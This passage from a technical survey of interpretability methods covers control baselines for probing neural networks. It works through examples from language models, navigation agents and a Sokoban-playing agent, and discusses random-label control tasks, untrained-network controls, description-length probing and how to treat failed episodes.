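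## Control probes that change the representation

A stop-gradient prevents a probe's training from adding information to the agent's state, but the probe can still score well for reasons unrelated to the agent's training. Suppose the maze probe correctly predicts which wall has the door 80 percent of the time. Researchers can measure how much of that score comes from the agent's learning by training a second probe on the same labels with a different input: an empty state, the state from another episode, the state of an untrained network, or the raw input.

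### Empty and swapped states

Replacing the agent's state with an empty one, usually a list of zeros, tests whether the labels are predictable without the agent. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), so if h is always zero, only the constants b affect the output. Training can then fit only how common each label is, so the probe always predicts "north" if most doors are to the north. If a probe trained on the agent's real states scored no better, it would have extracted nothing useful from the agent's memory.

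Beating a control whose score is fixed in advance proves little. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes video-language models for whether a clip has shown enough to answer a question. One of its controls reads a position where the input is the same token in every case, so its score is exactly 0.5. The paper reports this score to confirm the set-up works, but states that a control that cannot fail "should never be offered as evidence on its own".

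An all-zero state is also unlike any state that most working networks produce. This does no harm if researchers train the control probe on zeros from the start. But if they train a probe on real states and substitute zeros only in the test, it may score badly just because the input is unfamiliar. Random noise is an alternative. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) uses noise with the same variance as the real states, and *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) subtracts the score of a probe trained on random vectors from the real probe's score.

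Random vectors carry information about words if each word always has the same vector. Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained a probe on such vectors in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. The probe labelled parts of speech with 90 percent accuracy, about as well as a list of each word's most common label, because it had memorised which vector belonged to which word.

A control probe can be trained on states from other episodes, which have realistic values but no link to the label. Wijmans and colleagues used this control when they decoded where their blind agents had been. Homes have similar layouts, so a decoder might guess an earlier position from the way agents usually move. To check for this, they trained a second set of decoders on memories from randomly chosen other episodes. For positions 100 steps back, the error relative to the distance between the agent's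 past and present positions was 0.55 with memories from the same episode and 1.0 with memories from other episodes. A decoder that always guesses the agent's current position also scores exactly 1.0, so the memories from other episodes seem not to have helped.

Researchers can choose what the two episodes have in common. If a maze appears several times with its door in different places, they can take the swapped state from another episode in the same maze. Equal probe scores with the original and swapped states would then mean that the agent's memory identifies the maze but not the door's location in the current episode.

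As with zeros, researchers should train the control probe on swapped states, not just test it on them. Suppose that 60 percent of the doors are in the north wall and the rest are divided equally among the other three walls. A probe trained on real states will predict "north" about 60 percent of the time. If it is then tested on swapped states, its predictions are unrelated to the true walls, and only 41 percent of them are right. A probe trained on swapped states would learn to always predict "north" and would be right 60 percent of the time. Swapping only in the test would therefore make the real probe's lead over the control look 19 points larger than it is.

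### Untrained networks

An untrained-network control tests whether a network's design, with random weights, is enough to produce the probe's score. Zhang and Bowman credit Conneau and colleagues with using this baseline earlier in 2018. They trained recurrent networks on several language tasks, then trained probes to label each word's part of speech. Probe accuracy was 96.9 percent on a network trained to predict words in 63 million sentences, and still 93.8 percent on an untrained network.

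Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network preserved the identity of neighbouring words, and that the probe memorised which labels went with which combinations of words. To test this, they cut the probe's training data to 1 percent, which leaves few combinations to memorise. The untrained network's score fell to 74.5 percent, while the trained network's stayed at about 95. They also trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. A near-tie between trained and untrained networks can thus depend on how much data the probe gets, so the comparison is worth running with several amounts.

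In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) extended the comparison to whole sentences. They passed ready-made word vectors through three kinds of random network and trained only the final classifier. Over ten tasks, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random network by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random network, though it used older word vectors. Wijmans and colleagues cite this work as a reason for their own untrained control.

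Random networks do well because they preserve much of their input. In a suitable random recurrent network, the input history determines the state, and recent inputs leave the strongest traces. Spreading the input over more numbers also tends to make categories easier for a linear probe to separate. In one of the ten tasks, classifying questions by type, randomly projecting combined word vectors from 300 to 4,096 numbers raised accuracy from 81.5 to 88.8 percent. Wieting and Kiela therefore advise giving the control as many numbers as the trained state has.

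Language models with random weights show the same effect. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches three models for features that pick out groups of related words. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained copies, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities among the input vectors, which random layers partly preserve.

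If a probe scores about the same on a trained network and an untrained one, its score is no evidence of learning. For example, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed SynFlowNet, an agent that builds molecules step by step and is rewarded for making them drug-like. Linear probes could read eleven chemical properties from the agent's state, but an untrained network of the same design gave almost the same scores. For drug-likeness, the property the agent had trained on, the difference was at most 0.005. A S and colleagues concluded that the scores mainly reflect how the network's design represents atoms and bonds. The agent may still use these properties, since it can rely on information that its design provides.

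Training can also lower a probe's score. When Wieting and Kiela tested probes on which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, a random projection scored 97.1 percent and SkipThought scored 79.9. But SkipThought was better at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, at 69.4 percent against 62.9 for the best random network. A trained network may drop details that its task doesn't need, so a lower score on those details doesn't mean it learned nothing.

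Randomising only part of a network can show more precisely which training a probe's score depends on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper proposes comparing findings about trained networks with findings about randomised ones, and suggests variants such as resetting a single block or using a partly trained network. With a maze agent, researchers could keep the trained vision layers and randomise only the recurrent memory. If the probe's score did not fall, the training of the memory could not explain it.

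### A map the control called into question

For blind agents, the map decoder did much better on the trained memory than on the untrained one. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that had a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible surface. They couldn't use the memory transplant because this agent already walked nearly the shortest path, which left a second agent little room to improve.

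| Measure | Trained agent | Untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Map overlap (IoU) | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

The untrained agent's overlap was higher than the trained agent's 40.1 percent, perhaps because depth images show free space so directly that even a random network preserves some of that information. Without this control, the trained agent's score would have looked like good evidence of a map, since it was higher than the blind agent's 32.5 percent, although those two agents were tested in different buildings.

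The two measures can disagree because marking too much space as free can raise a decoder's overlap. If 40 of a map's 100 cells are free, a decoder that marks every cell as free has an overlap of 40 percent, although it uses no information about the building. Another decoder that marks 40 cells as free and is right about 22 of them has an overlap of only 22/58, or 38 percent.

Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on free and blocked cells. On this measure, the first decoder scores 50 percent and the second scores 62.5 percent. The untrained agent's 53.1 percent is close to what a decoder would get by giving the same answer for every cell, so the trained agent's memory probably holds some information about the layout.

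However, Wijmans and colleagues had used overlap as the measure for the blind agents, and switching to whichever measure favours the trained agent would defeat the purpose of the control. They concluded that the experiment gives no convincing evidence either way about whether agents with cameras build such maps. They added that these agents might keep a sparser record, such as a network of connected places, and fill in the details from what they see.

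### Raw input

In a raw-input control, the second probe takes the agent's observation as input instead of the agent's state. This tests whether a probe could compute the property from the observation alone. If the two probes perform equally well, the property is no easier to read from the state than from the observation.

In a toy agent trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, linear probes on the internal state predicted with high accuracy which goals the agent would pursue. Linear probes on its observations did equally well, because a player's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible goal obvious. Adding the state probes' vectors to the agent's internal state did not make it pursue other goals, but replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights with weights from copies trained on other goals did. The probes' equal accuracy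 counts against an explicit goal in the state, but the weights could still store goal-related behaviour.

The raw input can also contain the answer outright. When A S and colleagues trained control probes on lists of molecular features, they removed any feature identical to the property being predicted.

A control probe can also be too weak. By the data-processing inequality, a sufficiently powerful probe on the full history of observations would always do at least as well as one on the agent's state. So if the real probe beats a linear probe on the raw input, this shows that the agent has made the property easier to read. How much we learn about the agent from this depends on how hard the property is to compute from the input.

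### Finding plans in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that solves 97.3 percent of new puzzles, although its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with. The agent's recurrent memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

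The researchers suspected that the agent plans its routes square by square. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it later in the episode, and from which direction. They trained another to predict whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe's possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

The smallest linear probes read only the 32 numbers for the square in question and had 160 weights. Larger ones read a three-by-three block of squares and had 1,440. With so few weights, the probes had little capacity to work out a route themselves. The researchers trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with new puzzles.

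The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gives that answer would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The table shows the average F1 over the five answers, using the agent's best layer in each case.

| What the probe reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
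|---|---|---|
| Agent's state, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Agent's state, three by three squares | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, three by three squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square comparison favours the agent's state. A single square of the raw board shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent, while the agent's state at that square can contain information from the whole board, because the network's layers repeatedly mix neighbouring squares. The three-by-three comparison is fairer, and probes on the agent's state still score much higher. Even a linear probe that reads the whole board would do poorly at tracing a route around walls, so these results suggest that the agent computed the routes and the probes only read them. The scores also rose during training, mostly in its early stages, so the network's design alone is unlikely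 to explain them.

Bush and colleagues also used the raw-input control to test whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes were only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the researchers concluded that the agent doesn't plan this way.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found channels, each with one number per square, that predict the next move almost perfectly but not later moves. The case against a stored list of moves is therefore stronger for distant moves than for the next one.

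### Changing the plan

None of these controls shows that the agent follows the routes the probes read. It could compute them as a by-product and choose its moves some other way. To test whether it uses them, Bush and colleagues changed the routes in its memory and watched what it did. A linear probe has a vector of weights, wₖ, for each answer k. They added this vector to the agent's state g at a chosen square:

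g′ = g + wₖ

They built 200 puzzles in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short path, which it normally takes, or a long one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short path. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped there. In another 200 puzzles, they did the same for a box with a short and a long route to its target. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route.

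An intervention needs a control too, because any large change to the state might divert the agent from the short path. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Route and vector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
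| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked about 30 percent of the time in most cases, so a 35 percent success rate with the probe vectors would have meant little. The results for random vectors also varied a lot between sets. The probe vectors did better on every layer, but their lead was smallest for box routes on the first layer. In the examples shown, probes applied after the change read out a plan along the long route, which the agent then followed.

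A disturbance can push an agent off its usual path but is unlikely to make it better at puzzles. The researchers built 200 more puzzles in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent needs later. The agent solved none of them, but it solved most when they first made it stand still for a few steps, which gave it more time to compute. When they added a probe vector for stepping into the corridor, the agent could solve puzzles it otherwise failed, without the extra time.

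A high probe score did not guarantee this effect. Probes for box pushes scored best on the second layer, but in the corridor puzzles, adding box-push vectors to that layer worked no better than adding random vectors. Adding box-push vectors to the third layer worked much better than adding vectors for the agent's moves. Whether the agent uses a decodable property can therefore depend on the layer and the situation.

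The size of the change also matters. Very small vectors had little effect, and very large ones pushed the state so far from its normal range that the agent played badly. These tests also have to measure the agent's behaviour. A S and colleagues removed single features from SynFlowNet's saved states and found that particular probe scores fell, but this shows only how the probes depend on those features. They could not test whether the agent would build different molecules, because the trained network no longer existed.

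If an intervention changes nothing, it may have missed a second copy of the information. A successful intervention can also be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which causal methods produced convincing explanations of random networks, which is a reason to run interventions on randomised networks too.

Taufeeque and colleagues identified 59 channels in their Sokoban network that seemed to hold planned routes and 37 that did not, then tested the network by erasing each group. To erase a channel's memory, they set its previous value to zero and recomputed the channel from the previous observation alone, which kept the state closer to its normal range than simply zeroing the channel would. Erasing the 59 route channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the 37 others cut it by 10.5 percent. Because erasing more channels might do more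 damage whatever they hold, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which still cut the share by 41.3 percent.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move in 10,000 ordinary game situations. Probe vectors for box pushes succeeded 82.5 percent of the time, but those for the agent's own path succeeded only 20.7 percent of the time. Changing the agent-path channels directly succeeded 53.2 percent of the time. The researchers explain that these channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and their test included many moves when it was.

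## Control probes that change the labels

Researchers can also keep the agent's state as it is and replace the labels. This tests how much of the score depends on the probe itself rather than the agent's state, because a probe with many weights may score well by memorising the answer for each input, even if the answers are arbitrary. Hewitt and Liang (2019) describe how to measure this memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

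### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech. They used about 40,000 training sentences in which every word carries one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adverb". They built the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags drawn more often, as in the real data.
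3. Relabel the training and test text, so that every occurrence of a word has the tag drawn for it, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same states with the new tags, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's.

If the random draw gives "bank" the tag "adverb", the probe can't use grammar to predict that tag. It has to identify "bank" from the state and memorise the tag. For words that never appear in the training text, it can only guess, so the highest possible score is a little below 100 percent.

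The table gives the results for ELMo's first recurrent layer, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large hidden-layer probe differ by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. Most English words are usually used as only one part of speech, so a probe that memorised each word's tag would also do well on the real task. The large probe could have reached much of its 97.3 percent that way. The linear probe memorises far less and scores almost as high, so its result is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the state itself.

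A selectivity of 4.5 means that the probe had enough capacity to score nearly as well by memorising, so its accuracy can't show whether it did. The state may have contributed more than 4.5 points.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not make this one more selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 made the probe more selective and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by 0.1 points.

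Selectivity also revealed a difference between ELMo's second layer and an untrained recurrent network that read ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 96.6 and 96.3 percent. Comparing accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied on word identity in the untrained network and had to rely more on grammatical information in ELMo's second layer.

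Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a state genuinely encodes the property. But even the untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity alone isn't evidence of learning. Researchers need to compare against an untrained network as well as against changed labels.

### Why the random labels need structure

Some studies use a simpler control and shuffle the labels across all the examples. One occurrence of "bank" might then have the tag "adverb" and the next "verb", so a probe of any size will score at about chance on the test set, even if it memorises the training labels.

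In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 language models predicted which of three states a model's evidence was in, with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, every model's average accuracy was between 0.326 and 0.341. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), probes predicted whether two countries share a border. Accuracy with shuffled labels was 0.49 to 0.52 for all six models. The "selectivity" the paper reports is therefore roughly the probe's accuracy minus one half, and would be the same for a small probe and a huge one of equal accuracy.

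Shuffling labels is still a useful check, because a score above chance would reveal an error such as test answers leaking into training. But it does not measure how much a probe can memorise and reuse. Measuring that requires random labels that each belong to something that recurs and that follow the same rule in the training and test sets.

This requirement limits where control tasks work. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for parts of speech in six languages, but not for news topics, because each topic label applies to a whole article. They also found no obvious way to assign random labels to names that span several words. For both topics and names, they compared their probes with probes on untrained networks instead.

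Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) deliberately left out control tasks in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. Their probes count how often a letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in both the training and test sets, so a probe cannot memorise the answers for the test words. This is a good reason, though the split does not rule out every shortcut. "Apple" and "apples" count as different words, and a probe that has memorised one may get the other right if their states are similar.

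### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues, whose information-theoretic argument implies that researchers should use the strongest probe available, also objected to control tasks directly. They pointed out that a lookup table can solve a control task without trained weights. The table returns the assigned tag for every word in the training data and the most common tag for any other word. If 3 percent of the test words are new and the most common tag is wrong for 87 percent of those, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or 97.4 percent. They added that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and questioned why a good probe should be bad at it.

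A control task is meant to be solvable by memory alone, so the lookup table is less of a problem than it sounds. A probe is supposed to reveal what the network learned, and a lookup table that the probe built itself is no evidence of that. The objection is stronger against choosing a probe by its selectivity alone, since a probe can be selective just because it is weak. Hewitt and Liang accept this for grammatical relations between words, where a probe with a hidden layer was more accurate than a simpler one (92.3 percent against 89.0) but had a selectivity of −0.7. They suggest that researchers may still want the more accurate probe for this task.

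The large probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. These errors fit both sides' explanations. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate signs of "name" and "plural" that the network had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a still stronger probe would make fewer such errors.

### Scores that depend on the state

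The most problematic result for control tasks comes from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. They gave the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be tagged and had it predict the tag as its next token, rather than attaching a classifier to it. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a set of vectors equivalent to 200 extra tokens at the start of the input. They compared this prompting probe with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

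| GPT-2 and probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained, multilayer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained, linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Untrained, prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Untrained, multilayer | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Untrained, linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The prompting probe is the least selective of the three on the control task with the trained model. But it learned almost nothing on the untrained model, which suggests that it can learn the least by itself. To explain this contradiction, Li and colleagues questioned the assumption that a score on random labels is due only to the probe. If that were true, the score would not depend on the model, but all three probes did much worse on random labels when the model was untrained.

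The state can't contain the random tags, because the researchers drew them after the model was trained. But it does contain the word's identity, which the probe needs to look up the tag, and that identity is easier to read from some states than others. Hewitt and Liang's results also support this, since their linear probe scored 65.2 percent on random tags with ELMo's second layer, 71.2 percent with the first, and 75.7 percent with the untrained network. Using an untrained network made memorising the tags easier in their experiment but harder in Li and colleagues', probably because Hewitt and Liang's network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

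Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same state. When researchers compare networks or layers, they should report accuracy on both the real labels and the control labels, since a difference in selectivity may come from either.

Li and colleagues' preferred test also has a weakness. The prompting probe relies on GPT-2's own layers for most of its computation, and random weights disrupt those layers. Its score of 13.14 percent may be low only because the random weights broke the probe, so it may not show that the probe would learn little by itself on a working network. Li and colleagues say the reason for the poor score needs further study.

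The selectivity scores in their table can also mislead, because a probe that ignores the state can still have positive selectivity. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58 percent on the real tags and 6.58 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 6.00. The prompting probe's selectivity of 5.48 on the untrained model is no better.

### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to reach it. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob both have the network's states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs to send them, but Bob also needs the probe to recover the labels.

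In one version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to shorten the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block | states, probe trained so far)

where the sum runs over the later blocks. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples saves bits on nearly all the labels. One that has to memorise words keeps meeting new ones, and saves much less. In another version, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and training removes units that cost more to send than they save.

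Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's task with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's first recurrent layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent on the real tags and 91.9 percent on the random ones, but the block-by-block code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. After pruning, the probe's hidden layers had 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

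The contrast is sharper on ELMo's bottom layer, where accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). A word's vector there is the same in every sentence, so the probe cannot tell "love" the noun from "love" the verb. This doesn't matter for the random tags, because each word always gets the same one, a feature of control tasks that Pimentel and colleagues had criticised. The code was still longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173 for the real ones. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

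Description length removes much of the need to search for a suitably weak probe, but it doesn't separate the probe's effect from the state's. With the same probe design, the code for the random tags grew from 302 kilobits on the bottom layer to 717 kilobits on the top layer, because word identity is harder to read from higher layers.

### Two controls for chains of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) adapts control tasks to states that follow one another in time. The researchers tested two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 9,120 questions from 25 reasoning tasks. Each model wrote out its reasoning step by step, and the researchers saved its internal state at every token. They then asked the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the state at the end of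 that prompt with one of the saved states. If the model gave the right answer, they labelled the saved state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". On average, 17 percent of LLaMA's states and 28 percent of Qwen's were recovering.

A separate linear probe for each task and layer predicted this label from the saved state. The researchers divided the questions into five groups and tested each probe only on questions it had not trained on. The average AUC was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

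The probe might have learned only a state's position in the reasoning, since earlier states recover the answer more often. If 30 percent of states at token 10 and 10 percent at token 100 recover the answer, a probe that used only position would reach an AUC of 0.66 on equal numbers of states from the two positions.

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to deal with this. The origin control gives every state at a position the same random label, so all the states at token 10 might be "recovering" and all those at token 11 "failed". This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words. The same positions occur in every question, so the probe can memorise each position's label and apply it to new questions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Token 10 still has 30 percent of its states labelled "recovering"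 and token 100 still has 10 percent, but the questions that get this label are random.

| Average AUC | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control tests whether the probe is powerful enough to read a state's position and attach an arbitrary answer to it. The probe can do this to some extent, but not well enough to match the real score. The within-position control rules out the explanation that the probe scored well by learning how the success rate changes along the chain. That pattern alone gives an AUC of only about 0.55, so most of the real probe's success comes from telling apart states at the same position. Selectivity against this control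 was positive for all 50 probes, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe was close to chance.

Neither control rules out that the probe's score comes from differences between questions. If nearly every state recovers the answer to an easy question, a probe could learn to recognize easy questions and do well on new questions. The within-position control would not reveal this, because its shuffling also breaks the link between a question and its success rate. Shuffling labels only among the states of the same question would preserve each question's success rate and show how much of the score that rate explains.

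### Labels for an agent's episodes

The same problem is worse with an agent's states. Suppose researchers save 100 states from each episode in the maze and label them all with the wall the door was in. Consecutive states are nearly alike and share the same label, so 100 test episodes give 10,000 labelled states but only 100 independent examples.

Shuffling the labels state by state treats all 10,000 states as independent. With four equally likely walls, the control's accuracy would vary around 25 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so a real probe that scored 30 percent would seem far better than chance. But if the probe gives the same answer throughout an episode, its 100 guesses in that episode are all right or all wrong. The standard deviation is then about 4.3 points, and a score of 30 percent could easily occur by chance.

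Recordings of brain activity have the same structure, with many samples from each person. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), the standard deviation of scores was 0.114 when the researchers shuffled diagnoses between participants and 0.010 when they shuffled labels within participants. The tasks differed, so the shuffling may not explain the whole gap. One probe scored 0.670, compared with an average of 0.517 for the shuffled diagnoses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

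For the maze agent, the researchers should therefore give each episode's whole label sequence to another episode. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this for small networks that track a changing quantity, such as the number of open brackets at each point in a sequence. The labels keep their order, so this control preserves any link between label and step number, as the within-position control does, and also keeps neighbouring labels alike. For bracket depth, probes had an accuracy of about 0.242 with the swapped labels, the same as guessing from position alone, and 1.000 with the real labels. Agents' episodes vary in length, so the researchers should swap labels between episodes of similar length.

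Moving labels between whole episodes also exposes a bad train-test split. If states from the same episode are in both sets, a probe can identify the episode and predict the label it had in training, even a wrong one, so the control will score well above chance. Shuffling labels state by state would hide this error, because the training label would usually not match the labels of the episode's test states.

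If mazes repeat, the researchers can limit the swaps to episodes in the same maze, as with swapped states. The control then preserves how often each wall has the door in each maze, so it accounts for the kind of difference between questions that the chain-of-thought controls do not.

The researchers should repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the control matches or beats the real probe. If this happens in k of N shuffles, the usual estimate of the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so 100 shuffles can't give a value below 0.0099.

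Block shuffling does not measure how much the probe can memorise, because every probe design will score near chance on the shuffled labels in mazes it has not seen. To measure selectivity, the researchers need to attach random labels to something that recurs from maze to maze, as words recur from sentence to sentence. They could use the step number, as in the origin control, but the agent's current observation is usually a more likely shortcut. They could list the distinct arrangements of walls the agent can see and give each one a random label of north, east, south or west, which it keeps wherever it appears. For a blind agent, they could divide the area around the starting point into squares and give each square a random label. A probe that learns these labels well could also be predicting the door from the agent's surroundings, so a high score on the real labels would be weak evidence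 that the agent remembers the door.

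## Episodes the agent fails to complete

Researchers can score a probe only when its question has a right answer (the label), and a failed episode doesn't always have one. How they should treat failed episodes depends on how the failure affects the label.

Wijmans and colleagues sent a second agent to repeat a blind agent's journey, and left out episodes in which the blind agent never arrived because there was no completed journey to repeat. A probe for an agent's future moves in the puzzle game Sokoban can be checked against the moves the agent goes on to make, whether or not it solves the puzzle. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had a correct answer for every chess puzzle, but kept only those the network solved because they expected to see look-ahead there. When a probe predicts whether a run will fail, as in the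 work of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the outcome is the label, so removing the failures would leave nothing to predict.

### The 50 missing journeys

The blind agent had 2,000 steps to reach its target. It failed if it ran out of steps or stopped in the wrong place, which happened in 50 of the 1,008 test episodes (5 percent). Those episodes count as zeros in the agent's SPL of 62.9 percent but are excluded from the probe's 85.0 percent. On the episodes the agent completed, its SPL is 62.9/0.951, or about 66.1 percent, so a fair comparison puts the gap between agent and probe at about 19 points, not 22. The same correction removes about three of the nine points by which the control probes beat the agent.

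The 13-point gap between the real probe and its controls needs no such correction if all the probes ran on the same episodes. They should have, because the agent's walk determines which episodes remain before any probe starts. The untrained agent's memory comes from the same walk, and a memory of zeros can be paired with any episode. Wijmans and colleagues write only that the control "accounts for this". They averaged over five pairs of agent and probe, and each agent fails in its own set of episodes, so the real probe and its controls have to use the same episodes within each pair.

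### How much the missing episodes could matter

The 13 points describe only the episodes that the agent completed. Suppose someone could score the missing ones too. At worst, the real probe would score 0 in all of them and the control 100, and at best it would be the other way round. If m is the share of missing episodes and G is the gap on the rest, the gap over all episodes lies between

(1 − m)G − 100m and (1 − m)G + 100m

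With G = 13 and m = 0.05, the limits are about 7 and 17 points, so the real probe stays ahead whatever happens in the missing episodes, leaving aside sampling error. If the agent had failed in 40 percent of the episodes, the limits would be −32 and 48, and the control could be ahead overall despite the same 13-point gap. For a gap of this size, the sign is certain only if fewer than about 11.5 percent of the episodes are missing.

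The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind around 1990. They require no assumptions about why the data are missing, so they are often wide. Researchers can narrow them by adding assumptions, such as that the real probe does no worse than the control after a failure, but the conclusion then depends on those assumptions.

Wijmans and colleagues call the probe's task undefined in both directions after the agent fails. This is clearly right for the return journey, which starts at a target the agent never reached. For the outward journey, it is partly a choice. The failed agent still has a final memory and heading, so the researchers could place a probe at the original starting point with that memory and send it to the target. This would show whether the memory of an unsuccessful search helps, which is a reasonable question but different from the one they asked.

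Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a trial measures patients' quality of life after a year and some patients have died. In *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes Are Truncated by "Death"*, Zhang and Rubin (2003) argued that the outcomes of patients who died are not missing in the usual sense, because no hidden value exists. They also explained that comparing the survivors in each group can make a good treatment look harmful, since very ill patients whom the treatment keeps alive lower the treated group's average. They therefore defined the effect only for patients who would survive with or without the treatment. Nobody can observe who those patients are, so Zhang and Rubin derived bounds for the effect.

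The comparison among the blind agents' probes avoids this problem because the choice of probe can't change whether the agent arrives. A comparison of two agents avoids it only if researchers restrict it to the mazes that both completed. If one agent completes 90 of 100 mazes and another completes 60, there will be between 50 and 60 such mazes. Researchers have an advantage over doctors here because they can run both agents in every maze, while a patient gets only one of the two treatments. If the agents act partly at random, several runs per maze will show which mazes each one completes reliably.

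### Labels that exist after a failure

The Sokoban probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* predict where the agent will step, or push a box, later in the episode. The researchers take the probes' labels from the agent's actual moves, so unsolved puzzles have labels too. The agent solved nearly all its puzzles, so its failures could hardly affect the probes' scores.

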